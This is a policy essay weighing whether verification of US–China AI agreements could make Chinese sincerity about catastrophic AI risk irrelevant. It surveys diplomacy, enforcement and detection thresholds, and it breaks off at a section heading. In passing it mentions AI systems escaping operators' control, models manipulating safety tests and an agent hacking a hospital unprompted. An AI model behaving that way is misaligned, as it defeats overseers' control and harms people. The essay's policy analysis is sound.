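# Whether verifiable AI agreements make Chinese sincerity about catastrophic risk irrelevant

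## The question, and where US–China talks on AI stand

The most capable AI systems come from the United States and China, and since 2024 the two governments have talked, on and off, about the dangers of AI. Some researchers and officials think those dangers could be catastrophic. An AI system might carry out a cyberattack that shuts down power grids and hospitals, help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or escape its operators' control. Many of those who worry about this want Washington and Beijing to sign an agreement that limits how far, or how fast, developers may push AI. Such proposals raise a question about trust. If inspectors could catch cheating, would it matter whether Chinese leaders fear an AI catastrophe?

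Some people argue that China's sincerity about catastrophic risk would not matter if an AI agreement could be verified. Rivals that deeply distrusted each other have signed arms treaties, and inspections helped make that possible. Others reply that nobody can yet inspect AI well enough to verify compliance, so any agreement would depend on China's intentions.

Both sides are arguing about verification, which is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. For AI, much of the discussion centres on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is supplied by specialised chips, which, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

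The labels "China hawk" and "cooperation advocate" recur in the debate. A China hawk, as the term is used here, expects Beijing to exploit AI agreements and wants to keep or widen the American lead. A cooperation advocate thinks agreements with Beijing on AI risk are worth seeking and can be made to hold. Someone's view on verification doesn't follow from either label. A hawk could accept a treaty with strong enough inspections, and a cooperation advocate could believe that the treaty would collapse if Chinese leaders didn't share the fear behind it.

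### Sincerity, intent to comply and interest in the deal

People who ask whether the United States can trust China on AI may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them without noticing.

A government is *sincere* about catastrophic risk if its leaders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and would make real sacrifices to avoid it. Leaders who held back their country's best model for a year because their scientists could not show it was safe would qualify. A speech is weaker evidence. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which drew on the state news agency Xinhua. Xi may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying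 it, and specialists disagree about how much to read into Chinese statements of this kind.

*Intent to comply* is a government's plan to keep an agreement it has signed. Leaders who dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe could still intend to report every large data centre, as promised, because they wanted the Americans to keep reporting theirs. Fear of AI does not guarantee good faith either, because frightened leaders might sign a limit while planning to break it if they expected the other side to cheat and thought a secret programme was safer.

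*Interest in the deal* covers any reason a government has to prefer the agreement to no agreement, whether or not it fears catastrophe. The chip dispute gives China an obvious reason. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely. Beijing badly wants such measures to stop, as the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times), and it has reason to keep Trump friendly in the meantime. Talks on AI safety could help it do that, whatever Xi thinks about the risk of losing control of AI.

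The May 2026 Geopolitechs essay *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* points out that if the US government made American companies submit their strongest models for review before release, Chinese companies would catch up during the wait. American officials would then have their own reason to want similar reviews in China, since otherwise only American companies would be delayed.

The prospect of being caught by inspectors can deter a government from cheating on an agreement, but it cannot make leaders fear AI, and it does not by itself give them a reason to sign. So even if Chinese leaders do not fear an AI catastrophe, they would not necessarily break an agreement. They might keep it because it served their interests, or because they expected inspectors to catch any cheating.

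### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to an essay in Geopolitechs, the American side focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side criticised American restrictions on its AI industry. Some of the Americans complained privately afterwards that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the two sides never seriously discussed the risks of the most advanced models. These complaints are second-hand and come from one side, though the essay's author has taken part in unofficial exchanges between experts from the two countries. No second round followed for two years, but in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

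After Trump returned to office, there was little interest at first in reviving the talks, and the two governments argued mainly about chips. Geopolitechs attributes the renewed interest to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that proved alarmingly good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. By July the Chinese Foreign Ministry was saying that the two leaders had an "important consensus" on AI and that it was willing to help carry it out. Global Times' brief report, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), does not indicate what the consensus contained.

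Talks between officials, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, resumed in September as part of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. This was the first dialogue of the new series and came after the talks in Geneva, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the two countries' first AI dialogue.

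Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments described its results differently. A White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two governments would discuss the technology's "risks and benefits" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It promised the next exchange by November 2026 and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese readout of the leaders' talks was looser. It said Xi told Trump that the two sides *can continue* a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse (reported in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

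The White House announced a new body with a name and a deadline, while in the Chinese readout Xi suggested continuing a conversation. The subject matter also differs. "Risks and benefits" could cover almost anything, while "misuse and abuse" suggests people doing harm with AI more than AI systems escaping human control, though Xi also raised human control. The terminology is unsettled too. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but two months later Global Times still reported Xi as talking about "artificial intelligence".

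American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent set out a slightly fuller programme in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

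Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails".

The dialogue session due by November was a separate event. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

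### What the two governments have agreed

No commitment that either government has described in public limits how powerful an AI system the other may build or lets one country check on the other, although a few sound as though they might.

The incident channel comes nearest to an exchange of sensitive information. ABC News, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), described it as a joint agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Sources told Reuters that communication still ran largely through direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

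Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA what a working channel would require. Each government would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents, since otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the notices. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or heavy economic losses, such as an AI system knocking a hospital offline in a cyberattack that nobody ordered.

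Even a channel built to that design would rely on self-reporting. The government that had the accident would decide whether to report it, and no inspector would check. The channel could still be useful without sincerity. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally entered an American hospital network, Beijing would have a strong reason to explain quickly, before Washington mistook it for an attack. That reason would be much weaker if the accident stayed inside a Chinese laboratory and nobody abroad had noticed it. Beijing would then need goodwill, or some other interest in candour, to report it.

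Bessent's proposed exchange on testing is similar. The two governments would tell each other how they test models, which is far less than letting each other test them. Bessent also said only that he expected the exchange to happen, and his speech didn't bind either government to it.

The understanding on military AI is the only item that would forbid anything, and it concerns only how armed forces use AI, not what they develop. Its scope is unclear even from Bessent's own remarks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would cover a drone picking its target, while the second might cover only the order that starts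 a campaign.

VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Chinese state media's version of Xi's remark about human control is general and does not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Monitoring this promise would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions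 for people. Humans could then be involved in every decision but exercise little judgment. As the promise stands, each side has to take the other's word that it is being kept.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the joint guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails may lead to something, but it is hard to be confident because Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talk of cooperation harder.

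The dispute over Chinese sincerity, then, concerns proposed agreements that neither government has signed. Some of the proposals are far-reaching. The Geopolitechs essay reports that American experts have suggested both countries build a shutdown mechanism into their most advanced systems, so that humans could always switch off a model that behaved dangerously. Under such an agreement, each government would want to know whether the other had actually built the mechanism.

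## The case that verification makes sincerity irrelevant

If the United States and China both promised to build a shutdown mechanism, each would have to decide whether to believe the other. People who think verification can resolve this start from the concern that a country will fall behind if it holds back and its rival doesn't.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational for either government only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. If American companies slow down because safety research can't keep up with their models, but Chinese companies carry on at full speed, Wagman warns that the United States may lose its advantage in the most important technology of the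 century. And if Beijing restrains its own companies but believes that American ones are pressing ahead in secret, it has a strong reason to break its word.

She thinks each government needs evidence of what the other is doing, because she doesn't expect that confidence to come from trust. She also doesn't expect the two governments to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI.

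### Why fear of AI is not enough

Even if both governments feared AI, they would still need that evidence, because frightened leaders may also fear falling behind. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether America would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) use his answer to illustrate what they call the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may find an agreement that benefits both but have no way of knowing whether the other will keep it. They think the dilemma could become the main obstacle to a deal as the dangers of AI become more obvious, since by then both governments would want one.

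Suppose Chinese leaders sincerely fear an AI catastrophe. In this invented example, they value mutual restraint at 10 and an all-out race at 2. Racing while the Americans hold back is worth 6 to them, because they would gain power but still fear their own systems. Holding back while the Americans race is worth 0. They would hold back if they knew the Americans would too, but they don't know. If they think the Americans will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 6q + 2(1 − q), so they should hold back only if q is at least one third.

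That isn't very demanding. But suppose the same leaders also think being left behind would be a national disaster, and rate it at −20 instead of 0. They would now need to be about 85% sure of American restraint before holding back, which makes them far more likely to race even though they fear AI as sincerely as before.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon offered a general explanation of why such rivals get stuck. He asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. He argued that states often know more than their rivals about their own strength and plans, and have reasons to bluff. They also can't commit themselves to a bargain, because no authority stands above them to enforce it. A bargain that both prefer today may fail because one of them would gain by breaking it tomorrow. Fearon thought commitment was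 especially hard when striking first brings a large advantage, when power is shifting between the rivals, or when what they are bargaining over is itself a source of power.

Advanced AI may fit all of those descriptions. A government that agreed to slow down would give up some of the strength it might later need to hold its rival to the agreement. Inspection can reduce uncertainty about what the rival is doing now and may give early warning if the rival's future leaders change course, but it can't bind them.

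Even people whose fear of AI is not in much doubt face this problem. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures, which warned that AI could soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't announce that they would slow down, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

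The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) recommends a more modest remedy than a grand bargain. Each government would show the other enough of what it fears, and of how it is managing those fears, that suspicion would no longer be an excuse for recklessness. This seems worth trying, and it would need no inspectors. But in the example above, the Chinese leaders could be certain that the Americans were frightened and still doubt that they would hold back, since frightened governments sometimes race.

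### Evidence in place of trust

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause when the signs appeared, rather than set a permanent speed limit for AI. Her suggested signs include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research by themselves, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of compute. Development would slow or pause before anyone had built the dangerous system, since afterwards might be too late.

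Wagman's model for cooperation without trust is the international campaign against money laundering, on which she worked for years. In an earlier Fortune commentary, in May, Wagman (2026) urged governments to bring in people with experience of coordinating distrustful parties. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards and includes both the United States and China. Teams of assessors examine each country's laws and how well its authorities enforce them, so members don't have to take one another's word that their banks are clean. The task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more warily. This is expensive for the listed countries, so even a finance minister who cared nothing about money laundering would have a reason to tighten the rules.

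The comparison shows that governments can submit to outside scrutiny without liking or trusting the assessors. I think it is a weaker guide to AI agreements. The assessors mostly check whether a government is policing criminals and banks, whereas under an AI agreement the government itself might be the suspected cheat. Letting some dirty money through also doesn't give a country a decisive lead over its rivals.

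Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification hardware, makes a more technical case. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, its response to the employees' statement, argues that both countries could slow automated AI development "without having to naively trust one another". Verification would turn promises about AI into narrow claims that an outsider can check. A company might have to prove that a group of chips was only running existing models, not training new ones, that the model on those chips was the one that had passed certain tests, or that a training run was following agreed code and data. It would not have to hand over its customers' data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This secrecy matters because neither government would let inspectors in if it thought they would leave with its best model.

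Amodo expects such tools to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, and it cites nuclear verification as proof that rivals can build such systems. It has an obvious commercial interest in the subject, and its system is still a pilot. In the essay, Amodo mostly argues for doing the research now so that governments can choose a checkable agreement later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the compute used in training and ban some research. The paper estimates that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese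 company would catch up in around six months. Both countries therefore have to stop, and since neither trusts the other, each must be able to confirm that the other has no secret project. The draft gives special weight to checks that each country carries out independently, so that neither has to rely on anyone else's assurance.

### No trust, or no shared fear?

All these proposals do without trust, but it is easy to slide from there to the idea that they do without sincerity as well. The argument comes in a strong form and a weak one:

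- **The strong claim:** no shared concern is needed. Good enough verification would make even a government that dismissed the risk of AI catastrophe keep the agreement.
- **The weak claim:** no trust is needed, but both governments must want to avoid catastrophe. Verification then lets them act on that shared wish.

Only the strong claim makes Chinese sincerity irrelevant. The weak claim makes it a condition of the deal.

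Wagman makes the weak claim. She writes that the two governments may not need broad agreement, but "they need agreement on catastrophe". She thinks they can reach that agreement because neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system that could copy itself, escape oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

I'm not sure that is enough for her argument. Almost any government would agree that such an event would be terrible, but its leaders may not think it likely enough to justify slowing down when a warning sign appears and nothing bad has happened yet. Leaders who thought the danger remote could sign the list of warning signs and then dispute every claim that one had appeared. The other half of her proposal, making cheating detectable and damaging to the cheater, could work even on leaders who had no fear of AI.

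Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also make the weak claim. They assume that everyone has an interest in reducing risks that cross borders, and they present verification as a way for otherwise hostile governments to act on that interest.

Amodo doesn't discuss whether the two governments must share a fear of AI. Its title says verification is *needed*, which leaves open whether verification would be enough without that shared fear.

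The MIRI draft contains some of each. Scher and colleagues write that governments might support a halt without worrying about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, because a halt would also help prevent mass unemployment, war and the misuse of AI. This only partly fits the strong claim, since a government that feared AI-assisted bioterrorism would be sincere about catastrophic risk even if it didn't believe in misalignment. A government that only wanted to protect jobs would be a better test. To bring in other countries, or stop them from building dangerous AI, Scher and colleagues rely on a "very ASI-concerned coalition" led by Washington and Beijing (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which requires a good deal of shared concern. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

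The blog Continuations comes closer to the strong claim. It describes an enforced slowdown as a textbook case in which every participant does better than in an unrestricted race, and some of the benefits it lists are unrelated to catastrophe. China would gain time to build up domestic demand and depend less on exports, while the United States could fix its energy policies. These might be reasons to sign, but they are weaker reasons to comply, because a government that cheated undetected could benefit from both the slowdown and its own secret progress.

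### Amodei's terms for an agreement with China

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doesn't fit neatly under either claim. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress at the leading AI companies and proposes three steps towards it. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible, while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

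KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he doesn't want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones are free to advance. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious deal might limit how fast AI systems improve their own successors. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

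Amodei scales the agreement to what the parties can check, which seems right to me. But his main tool for verification is the embedded evaluator, and Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company solve the problem within that company, not between rival states. An American evaluator working at Anthropic might reassure Washington, but Beijing would have to trust that evaluator's findings or send its own evaluator.

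Amodei also wants to keep China behind. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". According to The Indian Express, he believes a wider lead would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. In November, he still supported both export controls and negotiation, asking the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

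The plan has some logic. If China were far behind, it would gain less from a few months of hidden cheating, and the Americans would have longer to respond. The plan relies on American leverage for much of what Wagman's plan gets from shared fear. But the chip controls will stay in place whatever China does, so they give Beijing no reason to behave well.

### How much detection is enough

A simple model illustrates how good verification would have to be to replace concern, but nobody has measured the quantities in it.

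Take a government that has signed an agreement and is wondering whether to cheat. The model assumes that its rival is complying.

- G is what the government would gain from cheating that nobody detects, such as a military or economic lead.
- L is what it would lose if inspectors caught it, through sanctions, say, or the collapse of an agreement it valued.
- D is the harm its leaders think that racing ahead would do to their own country. For leaders who don't fear AI, D is zero.
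- p is the chance of being caught.

If the government gets away with it, it ends up with G − D. If it is caught, the secret project stops before doing either good or harm, and the government loses L. Cheating therefore brings, on average, (1 − p)(G − D) − pL. When G is greater than D, that sum is zero or less, and cheating fails to pay, once

p ≥ (G − D) / (G − D + L).

The right-hand side is the detection threshold. Some invented values show how it moves:

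| Government | G | L | D | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned, moderate gain from cheating | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Concerned, moderate gain | 10 | 10 | 8 | About 17% |
| Unconcerned, very large gain | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Unconcerned, very large gain, heavy penalty | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50% |

In the top row, inspectors have to catch a cheat half the time. If the leaders come to think that racing would do their country 8 units of harm, inspectors need to catch only about one cheat in six. If D rises above G, the leaders wouldn't want to cheat even without inspectors, as long as they believed their rival was complying.

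So the more a government worries about catastrophic risk, the less reliable verification needs to be. Verification makes sincerity irrelevant only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter a government with no such worry, which in the third row means 90%. If inspectors had only a 60% chance of detecting a violation, the agreement would hold only with leaders who put the harm from racing at 75 or more, and Chinese sincerity would matter a great deal.

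The strong claim is therefore more plausible for some agreements than for others. Breaking a rule that companies must test models before release might bring only a small advantage, so mediocre inspection could be enough to protect it. A halt to the most advanced development would need better inspection, because a government that secretly continued might hope for a decisive lead. The agreements that would do most to prevent a catastrophe are probably also the ones that a government unconcerned about that risk would be most tempted to break.

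Raising L can help, as the bottom row shows. If an agreement gave China access to advanced chips, China would have something to lose by breaking it, whether or not its leaders feared AI. Under Amodei's plan it would have less to lose, since the controls would stay. But Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an AI catastrophe could make later penalties meaningless, so a good system must prevent violations as well as deter them. They favour chips with a built-in processor that blocks forbidden computations. If such chips worked and nobody could get others, a country that tried to cheat would gain nothing, and its leaders' opinion of AI risk would hardly matter.

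Chinese leaders likewise have to ask how much an American government would gain by cheating and whether they would detect it.

Much of the public argument about verification is about p, the probability of detecting a violation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* puts p very high. It argues that inspectors who worked on site, questioned employees and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, like trying to take off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That is persuasive for facilities the inspectors know about, but it tells us less about hidden ones.

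David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, puts p close to zero. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). If he is right, no realistic penalty would deter a Chinese government that saw a large gain in cheating. An agreement would then be safe only if China's leaders thought that winning the race would hurt China more than it helped.

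## The case that Chinese intentions still decide

Sacks squeezed into one sentence an argument that others have made at length. The fullest version comes from Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue roughly as follows:

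1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI gives each of them more power to get its way.
2. Beijing would therefore sign an AI agreement in order to gain an advantage.
3. American law would hold American companies to the agreement, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it.
4. Inspectors couldn't correct this, because AI is a general-purpose capability that nobody can count like missiles.
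5. So the agreement would restrain only the party that honoured it.

They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They argue that the United States should instead deny China the technology and go as fast as it can.

On this account, the outcome depends on whether Beijing intends to comply, and that depends on its political aims. Sincerity about catastrophic risk matters little to the argument, because a Chinese leader who feared an AI catastrophe but also wanted to displace the United States would still have reason to cheat.

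### Gray's paradox

The first step comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that political hostility drives countries to arm and also stops them from agreeing to disarm. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, explains what Gray called the arms control paradox, that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" because only countries friendly enough not to need it can agree to it. Gray also denied that negotiating about weapons could turn enemies into friends. He thought relations had to improve first, and arms agreements might follow.

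Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the thesis to China and Russia. He notes that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France, and argues that Beijing won't limit a military build-up on which its global ambitions depend. He would talk to Beijing and Moscow but not negotiate with them. Payne co-founded the institute where Trachtenberg and Dodge work, so the three views are not independent.

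Gray's thesis explains a good deal, but hostile governments can still share some goals. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) recalls that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose work shaped Cold War arms control, thought the purpose of arms control was to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Bitter enemies can share all three aims. China and the United States could be at odds over Taiwan and still both prefer that no AI agent shut down their hospitals.

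The paradox is also hard to test, because if two rivals sign a treaty and keep it, a follower of Gray can reply that relations must have improved or that the treaty didn't matter much. Washington and Moscow were still enemies when they set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Gray's followers could fairly answer that neither agreement cut the arsenals. The thesis is most persuasive about limits on whatever a government regards as the source of its power, and a halt to advanced AI would be such a limit.

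### Signing for advantage

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants AI arms control because China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. That motive wouldn't be unusual. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives advantage, disarmament and stability as the three main reasons governments negotiate. It finds that they often pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American negotiators would want an advantage too. A deal can still serve both countries if each gains more from the other's restraint than it loses from its own.

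It isn't clear that Beijing is eager to sign an AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as evidence that it is. But Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI talks with China in the Biden White House, believes that China deeply distrusts arms control. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union.

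Both accounts could be right if Beijing likes forums whose rules it can shape and dislikes limits that foreigners inspect. In that case an offer of strict inspection would be a useful test, since a government that planned to cheat would probably refuse it.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's essay in September by complaining of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A government that simply wanted America to slow down might have welcomed his call for slower progress. But Amodei also supported chip controls, which would have been reason enough for Beijing to object, so its reaction doesn't settle the question.

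Dodge and Hochberg also fear that an international AI body would help China catch up. They cite President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, after which some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. This is a good objection to sharing AI technology in the name of safety, but it has less force against an agreement that only checks what each side is doing.

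### If Beijing means to cheat

The most important claim is that Beijing "intends to cheat". This could mean that China would cheat whatever the inspectors did, or that it would cheat if it expected to get away with it, and these two readings have very different consequences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to the United States if China complies, −2 if inspectors catch China cheating early, and −30 if China cheats undetected. Suppose also that inspectors would catch nine violations in ten. If China cheats anyway, the agreement is worth −4.8 on average, and Washington should not sign. If the inspectors deter China from cheating, the agreement is worth the full 10. If inspectors would catch only one violation in ten, and China cheats because it is unlikely to be caught, the agreement is worth about −27 on average.

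Expecting a country to cheat is a reason to insist on inspection, but it is a reason to refuse a deal only if inspection would fail or nothing could deter the cheating. The blog post *If you can't trust, then verify* makes this argument with a Cold War example. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile.

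Dodge and Hochberg describe a Chinese leadership that will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage. A high risk of being caught might deter a government that calculates this way. Their own description therefore implies that an agreement's success depends mostly on whether verification can work.

One argument that Chinese intentions still decide would hold even if inspection were perfect. Inspectors can report a violation, but they can't make Congress or the president respond. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to do anything about it.

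### Whose courts would enforce it

One argument is that the agreement would be enforced unequally after both countries signed it. An American company that broke it might face prosecutors, lawsuits and employees who talk to reporters. A Chinese company that broke it with the Party's approval would have much less to fear from Chinese courts. Dodge and Hochberg say that China has long treated trade agreements this way, enjoying access to foreign markets while using state power to fend off enforcement at home.

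Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, reaches the same conclusion from a somewhat different starting point in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He thinks countries generally comply when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more. In his view, democracies with open research would comply in ways outsiders could observe, while compliance would in effect be optional for authoritarian states.

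The difference is real, but American law wouldn't automatically bind anyone. Koonin himself notes that the June 2026 executive order on testing advanced models is voluntary and, by its own terms, can't be read as a basis for mandatory licensing. Washington would probably need new legislation to hold its companies to a serious limit.

China already has considerable power over its companies. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that binding Chinese rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms behind generative AI services offered to the public. The rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing presence inside the laboratory. Beijing could use such powers to enforce an agreement if it wanted to. But having them doesn't show that it would use them against a project it had ordered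 itself, and rules for public services wouldn't cover a secret military system.

International inspection is meant to let Washington find out what is happening in a Chinese data centre without relying on a Chinese judge. But the United States would be at a disadvantage wherever inspectors couldn't go, because American reporters and whistleblowers might expose a secret American project while their Chinese counterparts kept quiet. Washington therefore has reason to demand more intrusive inspection than it would need for an agreement with another democracy.

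### A capability that nobody can count

Traditional arms control relies on counting objects and capping their number. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI the same way. The same model can draft a legal brief, write scam emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would find nothing changed afterward.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, makes a similar point about size. A 1922 treaty limited battleships by tonnage, but AI has no equivalent measure. The number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty may look just like one that breaks it. R Street, a free-market think tank, recommends that the two governments talk but sign nothing binding. It cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which grew despite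 a treaty banning such weapons. But that treaty had no routine inspections, so the case shows the danger of going without them.

Koonin places technologies on a scale of how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect, since they require enrichment plants and special materials. Biological weapons are in the middle, because companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He puts AI at the hardest end, writing that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks from outside like running a weather forecast, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds.

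That may be true of modest models, but it can't be true of the most advanced ones if other hawks are right about chips. McGuire says computing power is the most critical input to AI and that the amount needed for a leading model is growing exponentially. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much computing power as American firms this year, and he credits export controls with slowing China down. The controls couldn't have that effect if a bedroom and a credit card were enough to build a leading model.

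Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips can't show whether a model is writing briefs or scams, but counting may still help verify some agreements. A limit on very large training runs would restrict an activity that needs many chips for a long time, and no one would have to judge each use of the finished model. An agreement not to use AI for cyberattacks would be much harder to check.

### Chips that Washington can control but not inspect

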